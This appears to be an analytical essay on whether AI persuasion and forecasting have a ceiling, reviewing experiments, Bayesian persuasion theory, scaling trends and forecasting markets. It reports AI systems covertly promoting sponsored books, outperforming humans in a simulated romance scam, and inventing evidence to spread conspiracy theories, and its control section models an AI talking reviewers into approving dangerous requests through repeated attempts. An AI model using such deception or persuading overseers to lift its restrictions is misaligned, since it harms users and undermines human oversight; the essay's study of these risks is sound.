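Success at changing opinions may not predict success at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people in the UK to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

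Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so they are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. In a more informative comparison of eight persuasion strategies, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

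The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. An AI that excels at changing opponents' minds with facts may therefore have a smaller advantage in getting supporters to act. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't measure that advantage.

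AI can also influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from an online catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people when a search engine placed those books near the top of its results, and by 61.2% when an AI assistant recommended them persuasively.

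Just listing the sponsored books first in a chat had little effect (26.8%), so most of the effect came from the persuasion. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered the rate only to 55.5%, and that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers told the AI to hide what it was doing, its success rate fell to 40.7%, but people became even worse at identifying the books it was promoting.

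The AI persuaded people to choose one book over another, but most of them valued neither very highly. When offered $1 in place of the book they had chosen, about two-thirds took the money. The experiment also compared the AI with a search engine rather than a good human bookseller, who might have done as well.

### Requests with a higher personal cost

The participants in all these experiments were paid volunteers who typed messages to strangers and risked little. Outside a paid survey, many would have left before the AI had made its 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results may not apply to spoken conversations or to persuaders people already know and trust, such as friends or doctors.

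*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), compared AI and human operators in a simulated romance scam. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

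The difference is only six people, mostly from one university population. The human partners weren't real scammers, and the AI recommended a different app than they did, which may explain part of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't show that AI would be better at taking people's money.

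AI has been worse than people at collecting debts in at least one large test. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers. The lender left nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passed larger ones to people within six days. Debts just below and just above 300 yuan should otherwise be similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of the caller. The AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue balance after about a month, and was still about 5 points behind after a year.

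In a separate randomised experiment, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. If they are right, making the AI more intelligent wouldn't remove its disadvantage as long as people knew they were talking to an AI. But the lender was still upgrading its AI's speech recognition in 2021, so its AI callers were much weaker than today's systems.

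Two other field experiments in loan collection had the opposite result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents that didn't disclose that they were AI outperformed human workers by 49 to 94%, but only when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether concealment explains the different results.

Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind requests that go against a person's own interest. Debt collection comes closer to this than petitions or £1 donations do, but repaying a loan can still be in the borrower's interest, since this lender's customers could lose access to credit if they defaulted.

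## Estimates of the persuasion ceiling from theory and extrapolation

The experiments so far give only a lower bound on the persuasion ceiling. Economists have calculated an upper limit for one kind of listener, who reasons perfectly and never hears a lie. For real people, researchers can only extend the trends in the experiments and estimate where they would level off.

### The prosecutor and the judge

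In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants to win every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers acquitting a guilty defendant as bad as convicting an innocent one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how reliable his methods are.

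If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and he picks an investigation that implicates all of them and 300 of the 700 innocent ones. The judge knows that half the people it implicates are innocent, but she convicts anyone with at least a 50% chance of guilt, so she convicts all 600, or 60% of the defendants.

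No honest prosecutor can beat 60%. Evidence that sometimes raises a rational judge's estimate must lower it at other times, so that her estimates average out to her starting belief. If that belief is p, and she needs a probability of at least t to convict, then

highest share convicted = p / t

as long as p is below t. With a starting belief of 5% and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%.

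Revealing the whole truth would convict a share p of defendants, so choosing which evidence to show multiplies the prosecutor's conviction rate by at most 1/t, where t is how sure the judge must be to convict. The rate can double if she must be 50% sure, but can rise by only 11% if she must be 90% sure. People presumably want to be very sure before they hand over their savings. If they reasoned like this judge, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that even a brilliant persuader could hardly ever talk them into acting against their own interest.

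To reach the limit, the prosecutor needs to know the judge well. Robertson studied a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one, and found that the prosecutor can still gain, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much she minds. If she minds a wrongful conviction twice as much as a wrongful acquittal, she must be 67% sure of guilt to convict, and the limit falls to 45%. A prosecutor who assumed a threshold of 50% would bring evidence that made her only 50% sure, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is. If he assumed 30% when the true figure was 25%, the investigation described above would never produce a conviction. Knowing the audience better can therefore make a persuader far more successful without raising the limit.

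The prosecutor also has to commit to his investigation before he sees the result, which real persuaders rarely do. But a review by Kamenica (2019) explains that the limit is the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and then reveals only the verifiable facts that suit him. The limit therefore also applies to cherry-picking, provided the listener knows how many facts the persuader had to choose from.

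### What breaks the limit

Many listeners don't allow for cherry-picking. Suppose the prosecutor presents three experts who believe the defendant is guilty. A rational judge would ask how many he had consulted and, if he said ten, count the other seven against him. A judge who didn't think to ask might convict almost anyone, since a prosecutor who consults enough experts will usually find three who agree with him.

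Lies also remove the limit if the judge believes them. A prosecutor who could forge laboratory reports without raising suspicion would win every case. He could also change what the judge wants. If he convinced her that freeing a criminal was two and a half times as bad as jailing an innocent person, her threshold would drop to about 29%, just below her starting belief of 30%, and she would convict every defendant without hearing any evidence.

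Even honest evidence can beat the limit if the truth favors the persuader more than the judge initially believes. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara show that a persuader can sometimes gain when she and her listener start with different beliefs, even if she couldn't gain when they agreed. If the judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty but the true figure is 60%, the same investigation leads the judge to convict 77% of them. If the true figure is 10%, the judge convicts 49%.

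Experiments on real people contradict the model. Honest evidence can't raise a rational listener's belief on average, so the prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision flips at a threshold. But in the contests between AI and human persuaders, average agreement with the policies rose by 5 to 14 points. The comparison is loose because agreement with a policy depends on values as well as beliefs, but the participants clearly discounted one-sided arguments less than the judge would.

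The model is also hard to apply to a real argument, because someone has to list every possible state of the world and how likely each one is. This is easy when the only states are "guilty" and "innocent", but *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of what the model implies for persuasive AI, includes the objection that such a list would be practically impossible to write for most questions. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what a persuader has to exploit than for estimating the ceiling.

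### The end of the scale and the other side

A persuader can't move anyone past the end of the measurement scale, however badly that person reasons, and people who already agree have the least room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. They think this difference may partly reflect the lack of room. The same persuader will therefore look more skilled with opponents than with supporters.

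A rival persuader can lower the ceiling much further. Suppose a defence lawyer could investigate the 600 defendants the prosecutor implicated and prove which were innocent. The judge would then convict only the 300 who were guilty, and the conviction rate would fall back to 30%.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked with an AI that argued it was true, and their average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, an AI told them that the first conversation had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their average belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a later version of the experiment, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes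 to control people went from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and to 10% after the second.

This rebuttal was nearly ideal because it came immediately, reached everyone and answered the specific falsehoods each person had heard. A real opponent might arrive weeks later without knowing what the first persuader had said. But the result suggests that someone who has just been persuaded isn't necessarily hard to persuade back.

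In a contested election, the difference in persuasive skill between the two sides may therefore matter more than the skill of either. If the effects simply added up, neither side would gain when both used the same AI. If one side used an AI with an effect of 13.9 points and the other used coached debaters with an effect of 9.7, the AI's side would gain about 4 points among people who heard both.

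### Bigger models, better training

AI developers can make a system more persuasive in several ways, and measuring the gain from each shows which ones might still produce large improvements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, which averaged 9.4 points.

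| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a persuasion predictor, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |

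The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The gain from post-training was larger than the 3.2 points expected from using 100 times as much computing power. At 3.2 points per 100-fold increase, doubling the effect of the more persuasive version by size alone would take about 25 million times as much computing power.

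The persuasion predictor was a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their replies were more alike, so selecting among them made less difference.

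The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. They chose the best combinations using one part of the data and measured their effect on another, so that lucky results couldn't inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Opponents start below 50 on the scale and could move more than 50 points, so even this combination would leave them far from the end of the scale.

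The newer AI systems that later beat the elite debaters provide a rough check on that figure. They made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 22 in the best combinations of 2025. In the 2025 data, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Fifteen more claims should therefore have raised the effect from 15.9 to about 20 points, but the newer systems had an effect of 13.9. The two sets of experiments used different issues and counted claims differently, so the 2-point gap between 15.9 and 13.9 means little. Still, the results give no sign that a year of progress in AI made a single political conversation much more persuasive.

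For single written messages, size seems to matter even less. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models on nearly 26,000 Americans. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, was about 2.9 points more persuasive on average. Much of that gain may have come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the smallest models often failed to do. Once the researchers adjusted for these two factors, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores on both, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on them.

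Returns can diminish without ever reaching a ceiling. If every tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points, each further point takes a larger increase in size, but the gains never stop. The curve that fitted the data best levels off, and it implies that a model 100 times larger than the biggest in the study would gain only 1.25 points. Another plausible curve, a power law, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the first curve and 1.51 for the second. The two curves therefore describe today's models almost equally well, but their predictions for the larger model differ by about a factor of four.

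The study puts the ceiling for single messages at about 12 points, but only for models not trained to persuade. Conversations have already exceeded it. A trend can show where one method stops improving, but not whether someone will find a better one.

### How many more claims would fit

Another estimate uses the number of claims an AI makes, which is limited by how much people can read in one conversation. The calculation below is illustrative, because it assumes that claims cause the persuasion and that each doubling of their number has the same effect. No one has shown either.

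When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. Going from 12 to 37 is 1.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 2.6 points.

The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply over about six replies, or 1,764 words in total. Reading them at an assumed 240 words a minute takes a little over 7 of the conversation's 14 minutes. If people had spent all 14 minutes reading, the AI could have made nearly twice as many claims, which would have raised its effect from 13.9 to about 16 points. The table shows how this estimate changes with reading speed.

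| Words read per minute | Minutes spent reading | Extra doublings that fit | Estimated ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| 240 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| 350 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 17.7 |

These figures are generous in that people also need time to think and type, but the AI could also fit more claims into the same number of words. The restricted version made about one claim every 30 words, and the unrestricted version about one every 50. At one claim every 30 words, 1,764 words would hold about 59 claims, which would add 1.7 points without any extra reading. That rate and a full 14 minutes of reading would bring the estimate to about 18 points.

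This would put the ceiling for a single text conversation about 8 points above the coached debaters and 4 above today's AI. Given the uncertainty in the 4.2-point difference alone, each doubling could add anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 points. Readers would also start to skim at some point, after which extra claims would have no effect.

The estimate leaves out better ways of choosing claims. An AI that found the fact most likely to change a particular person's mind might need only one sentence. The estimate also leaves out voice. People usually speak more slowly than they read, so a spoken conversation would hold fewer claims, but a warm voice might make up for that. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled, non-judgmental listening added nothing.

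Relationships and repeated contact could matter more. People may trust a friend's one-line message more than a stranger's 37 claims, and they might come to similarly trust an AI companion they talk to every day. Repetition could also build up an effect that would otherwise fade. In the 2025 conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If an AI repeated the conversation every month and added 13.9 points each time, and 40% of the total remained a month later, the effect would settle at about 23 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. But later conversations would probably add less, since the AI would already have used its best arguments.

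### Whether false conclusions have a lower ceiling

The prosecutor example implies that an honest persuader has a harder time convincing people of false conclusions than true ones. The prosecutor's best investigation leads the judge to convict every guilty defendant but only 43% of innocent ones. If the judge starts with a 5% belief in guilt and needs 90% to convict, the best honest investigation would lead the judge to convict only about 0.6% of innocent defendants.

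Early experiments with AI seemed to support the idea that truth has an advantage in persuasion. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But an AI might have been just as good at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories.

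In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had each participant name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly told the AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

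Participants learned only afterwards that the AI might have misled them. A perfectly rational person who trusted it to argue only for what was true would also have moved towards whichever side it took. So the result may reflect too much trust in the AI rather than bad reasoning, and in this model misplaced trust is enough to remove the limit.

Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes of mind. The AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but 7% when it argued for one. When it argued for a theory, people more often came to think the theory might have some truth to it.

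When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. Part of the reason for the smaller effect is that in 15% of the conversations where it was meant to argue for the theory, it didn't really do so, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. But even when it did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of the standard version's effect. Requiring accuracy therefore lowered the ceiling on how far GPT-4o could persuade people of false conclusions by about a third, or by nearly two-thirds if the conversations in which it changed sides count as failures.

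The remaining effect came largely from true facts that gave a false impression. An AI can accurately report that a government once ran a secret medical experiment and leave the listener to conclude that the government is running another now. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time won't find anything wrong. A rational judge would ask what the AI had left out, but most people don't know enough about the subject to ask.

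The final experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points when the researchers told it to raise belief. Of the three models that complied, Claude was the most persuasive and made the smallest share of false claims (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that more lying didn't guarantee more persuasion.

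These effects equal or exceed the estimated ceiling for a political conversation. The participants picked theories they were unsure about, which probably made them easier to move than people with settled views on immigration or tax. There was also no control group, although earlier studies found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The estimate of 15 to 18 points shouldn't be applied to every kind of belief.

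People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the final experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share them. The proportion who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points with any model when the AI argued for it. A false belief needs new believers to repeat it in order to spread, so the ceiling for spreading falsehoods may be lower than for implanting them.

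### Arguments for and against a much higher ceiling

Most tests of personalisation have found little or no gain in persuasion, although some people expect AI to become far more persuasive once it has enough personal data. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 received data about individual users, but its tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage, and the 2025 conversation experiments found a gain of less than half a point.

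But those conversation experiments gave the AI little more than age, gender, politics and a short explanation of the person's current view. Ten years of someone's messages could show an AI whom she trusts and which arguments have changed her mind. The existing results are good evidence against large gains from a demographic profile, but weak evidence about how much more persuasive an AI could be with that message history.

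Some evidence also suggests that choosing better messages could help a lot. In the single-message study, the true effects of different messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, even after adjusting for the model and the issue. If those effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten messages would be about 5 points more persuasive than the average one, which had an effect of 5.8 points. Some of that variation came from weak models that wrote nonsense, so the gain for a good model would be smaller. Someone would also have to identify the best message, which campaign professionals have been unable to do without testing.

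A persuader might also exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome, and will pay £10 each time to swap for the one she likes better. A persuader who knew this could sell her three swaps, leaving her with her original holiday and £30 less, without lying to her or changing her preferences. If AI could find many such loops in ordinary people's preferences, it could lead them to act against their own interest in the same way. But most people would notice by the third payment, and nobody has shown that real preferences contain many loops worth exploiting.

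The main counterargument is that persuasion happens in noisy social settings. A politician's success depends on the economy, her opponents and the mood of the country, so what looks like genius may be good timing. Rising to power repeatedly in very different circumstances would be better evidence of talent, but few politicians have done it. Salespeople also owe much of their success to finding willing customers and making many attempts.

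Noise makes persuasion harder to learn. A chess game ends in a clear result, but a persuader rarely finds out which sentence changed someone's mind. The persuasion predictor was trained on more than 56,000 conversations, many more than most canvassers have in a career, and still added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models. A predictor that could also choose between different strategies might have done better, since this one only chose between replies written under the same instructions.

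Noise doesn't limit persuasion in the way it limits forecasting. Nobody can forecast a fair coin toss better than chance, but a message that moves half its audience by 40 points and has no effect on the rest has an average effect of 20 points, even if nobody can predict who will be moved. A low ceiling on persuasion would have to come from something else, such as people's resistance to changing their minds or their unwillingness to keep listening, which is easy to underestimate from experiments with paid participants.

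## What a ceiling would change in forecasts of AI

People often forecast AI by extending a trend. If a skill has a ceiling, the extended trend will eventually overshoot it, and whether that happens next year or in the 2030s depends on how high the ceiling is.

### Extending the trend line

In July 2026 Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the best AI forecasters scored about 31 on his scale, compared with 36 for top professionals, and that AI was gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that pace, AI would pass the professionals around the end of 2026. It would reach 56, his lowest estimate of the ceiling, in late 2028 and 85, his highest, in mid-2031. It would also reach a perfect score, which is impossible, near the end of 2032, so progress has to slow before then.

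Suppose that progress slows in proportion to the distance left. If AI started at 31 and gained 0.9 points a month at first, its score after t months under a ceiling of C would be

score = C − (C − 31) × e^(−0.9t / (C − 31))

The table compares three ceilings with a straight line.

| Ceiling | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37.3 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| 56 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 49.2 |
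| 85 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 55.4 |
| None (straight line) | 41.8 | 52.6 | 63.4 |

A ceiling of 40, just above the professionals, would show fairly soon, because by July 2028 AI would be 13 points below the straight line. Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one after two. That seems reasonable for distinguishing a ceiling near the human level from no ceiling in sight. But after two years, ceilings of 56 and 85 would still give scores only about 3 points apart. AI could pass the best human teams and keep improving for years before anyone could tell how much room was left. A slowdown could also have another cause, such as developers running short of money or training data.

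The starting point is uncertain too. Alexander got 31 by extending the trend for ordinary AI models to July and adding nine months of progress, or about 8 points, for the scaffolds that specialised systems use. His other estimates of the lead from scaffolds range from six to twelve months. At 0.9 points a month, that range spans about 5 points, as large as the gap he found between AI and the professionals.

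Earlier projections missed in both directions. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI could pass the site's ordinary users by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. In May, ordinary models were still approaching the users' combined forecast, but specialised bots had almost tied with the Pros, a year earlier than projected. Extrapolating from the FutureEval team scores in mid-2025 would have given a worse projection, because the bots had fallen further behind in each of the previous two quarters. During the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. A bot did win, though a single result doesn't prove that their forecast was wrong.

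Test results for AI also arrive late. Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, explains in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a year-long tournament shows who was best a year ago. That works for people, who don't change much in a year. If AI improves by 0.9 points a month, a year-old result would be about 11 points out of date. Shorter questions reduce the delay, and the Forecasting Research Institute can place a new system on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, but forecasts about what will happen in five years still take five years to score.

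### What a small advantage is worth

A ceiling a few points above the best humans may sound unimportant. Betting shows why it might not be. Suppose a market puts an event at 50%, and a forecaster correctly believes that the chance is 54%. To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should bet 8% of it, the 54% chance of winning minus the 46% chance of losing. (John Kelly of Bell Labs published this rule in 1956.) A win multiplies her money by 1.08 and a loss by 0.92, so the average growth rate per bet is

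0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.3%. After 1,000 independent bets, she would typically have about 25 times what she started with, although about one such bettor in ten would have lost money.

A small error or fee could wipe out most or all of the gain. If the true chance were 52% and she still bet 8%, her money wouldn't grow. A fee of two cents on each 50-cent contract would cut her growth rate by three-quarters even if she bet the right amount.

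The forecaster at Alexander's lowest ceiling would do much better than this, because her 54% is an average and she would typically say 64% or 36% when the market is at 50%. If those probabilities are right, her money grows by about 4% a bet, and she needs only about 80 bets to multiply it by 25.

But she would soon run out of people to bet against. Alexander says that a skilled human can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. An AI can get around this limit for a while by betting on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked the developer who had turned $35 into nearly $2 million whether his AI could do it again and make $200 billion. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the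 future* reports that Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen expects AI to dominate such sites soon, leaving little profit for ordinary users.

AI forecasters may have no advantage in the busiest markets. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and found that it only matched the market. According to the AI's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market information. A forecaster who repeats the market price can't profit from it, however accurate the price is.

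Outside markets, a better forecast is worth something only when it changes a decision. Suppose a factory would make $400 million without a new tariff and lose $600 million with one. The company should build it only if the chance of a tariff is below 40%. If the company believes the chance is 39% when it is really 43%, it will build and take an expected loss of $30 million. If it believes the chance is 20% when it is really 24%, it should build either way, so the better forecast is worth nothing.

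Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that such calculations leave out much of the benefit. He thinks a better forecaster would also be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers that nobody had thought to write a question about, such as an unexpected pandemic. That is plausible, but no tournament measures these abilities, because every tournament starts from a list of questions.

### Close elections

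A small advantage in persuasion could matter most when an election is nearly tied. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A persuader who wins over 1 in 100 of the people she talks to would need about 27,000 conversations to switch that many voters, while one who wins over 2 in 100 would need about 13,500.

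But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, so a campaign would have had to pay for conversations in every competitive state. Its opponents could have used the same persuader.

Timing is another obstacle. A bettor's winnings carry over to her next bet, but most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues checked months later. A campaign that starts early would therefore lose most of its gains before election day. If it waits until the last two months, it faces voters whom canvassers have found almost impossible to persuade in general elections. The campaign also has to find people willing to talk to the AI, whereas the experiments paid people to stay.

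So far, the predicted harm to elections hasn't clearly appeared. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor listed election manipulation among the AI risks that people had widely expected soon but that had not materialised. That is weak evidence about later systems, and manipulation that swung a few hundred votes would be hard to detect. Even a short-lived effect can have lasting consequences, because the winner stays in office for years after voters change their minds back.

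### Price, speed and the number of copies

An AI could have a large effect without being any better than people. Alexander's five-minute, $8 forecast was about a project to end respiratory infections. He asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and it gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The Hindustan Times puts the price of a forecast from human superforecasters at more than $10,000, enough to buy 1,250 forecasts at $8 each. The similar answers don't show that any of them was right, but if they are equally good, the lower price would let more people afford forecasts.

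Forecasts that cheap let people ask sets of questions that would be too expensive to give to a human team. Suppose a government wants to know whether a policy would damage the economy, and the answer might depend on ten other yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is a war. Those conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that researchers think forecasting every combination might separate the policy's effect from everything else, and that at least one company is trying something similar. At the prices above, the full set would cost about $8,000 from an AI and more than $10 million from people. Nobody has studied how well this works, and errors in a thousand forecasts could easily hide a small effect.

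Running more copies of an AI forecaster doesn't make its forecasts much more accurate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The FutureEval results also got worse when Metaculus averaged in more of the weaker bots. So a ceiling would still limit accuracy, even as people could afford to ask more and more questions.

Persuasion could also become much cheaper without becoming more effective. At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues paid their elite debaters, a typical 14-minute chat cost roughly £15.50, so a million would cost about £15.5 million and take 233,000 hours. If an AI that was only as persuasive as the debaters could do it for 10p a chat, a million would cost £100,000, and it could hold thousands of them at once. But however many copies of the AI are running, people have a limited number of hours to give to strangers, and they may give fewer once such messages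 are everywhere.

People may not act on forecasts, even cheap ones. Alexander asked the two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, enforced by verifying what data centres are doing. People in his movement had put a lot of money and effort into getting one. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views. He may be right, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters on questions about AI's progress, but anyone could give the same reason for rejecting an unwelcome forecast.

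### Keeping control of AI

In their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the ceiling to argue that people can keep AI under control. They reason that controlling AI systems is "much more tractable" if the systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Persuasion matters here because an AI that could talk anyone into anything could talk its overseers into switching off its restrictions.

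Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend don't depend on a person resisting an argument. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires, or install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of asking a human to approve every action, because either the human soon approves everything without looking or competitors who skip the step win.

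Persuasion still matters because people set the limits on what an AI may do and can change them. Suppose an AI can persuade one reviewer in five to approve a dangerous request. If two reviewers must approve it separately and their mistakes are independent, the AI succeeds 4% of the time. Over ten such requests, it has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. So even a fairly low ceiling on persuasion isn't enough for safety if nobody notices the repeated attempts. The AI's chance of success is probably higher when both reviewers read the same argument, because their mistakes are then less likely to be independent.

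In his first reply to the essay, Alexander argued that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their September 2025 guide that he had misread them, since they don't think biology sets the limit of human ability. They also said that irreducible error can change, as when better polling lowers it, and that AI can improve human forecasts as well as machine forecasts. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze".

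This makes the claim more sensible but harder to test, since a human team that is allowed to use AI can always match the AI by copying its forecasts. Such a tie would not be evidence of control, because a team that only copies an AI can't tell when the AI is wrong. The argument about control works only if the humans add something, such as catching mistakes that the AI misses.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also separates the safety argument from the economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies, laws and habits change slowly, and they say a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't make anyone doubt this. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated to Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that these bottlenecks would spread the effects over decades, whatever the charts of AI capability showed. An AI that became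 far better than people at forecasting would therefore weaken their case for control but leave most of their economic case unaffected.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that events are already refuting both predictions. For persuasion, it cites reports linking chatbots to several suicides, including that of a 14-year-old, and to a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Unlike the experiments, these cases involve people acting against their own interests. But an individual case can't show how much the chatbot contributed, and chatbots have so many users that some would have come to harm anyway. The paper also argues that, wherever the ceilings lie, an AI that helped people design a dangerous pathogen could cause a catastrophe without being especially good at either forecasting or persuasion.

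### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI won't take power by outplanning people, because the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to add much to long-range planning. They expect people helped by AI systems built for short tasks to be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

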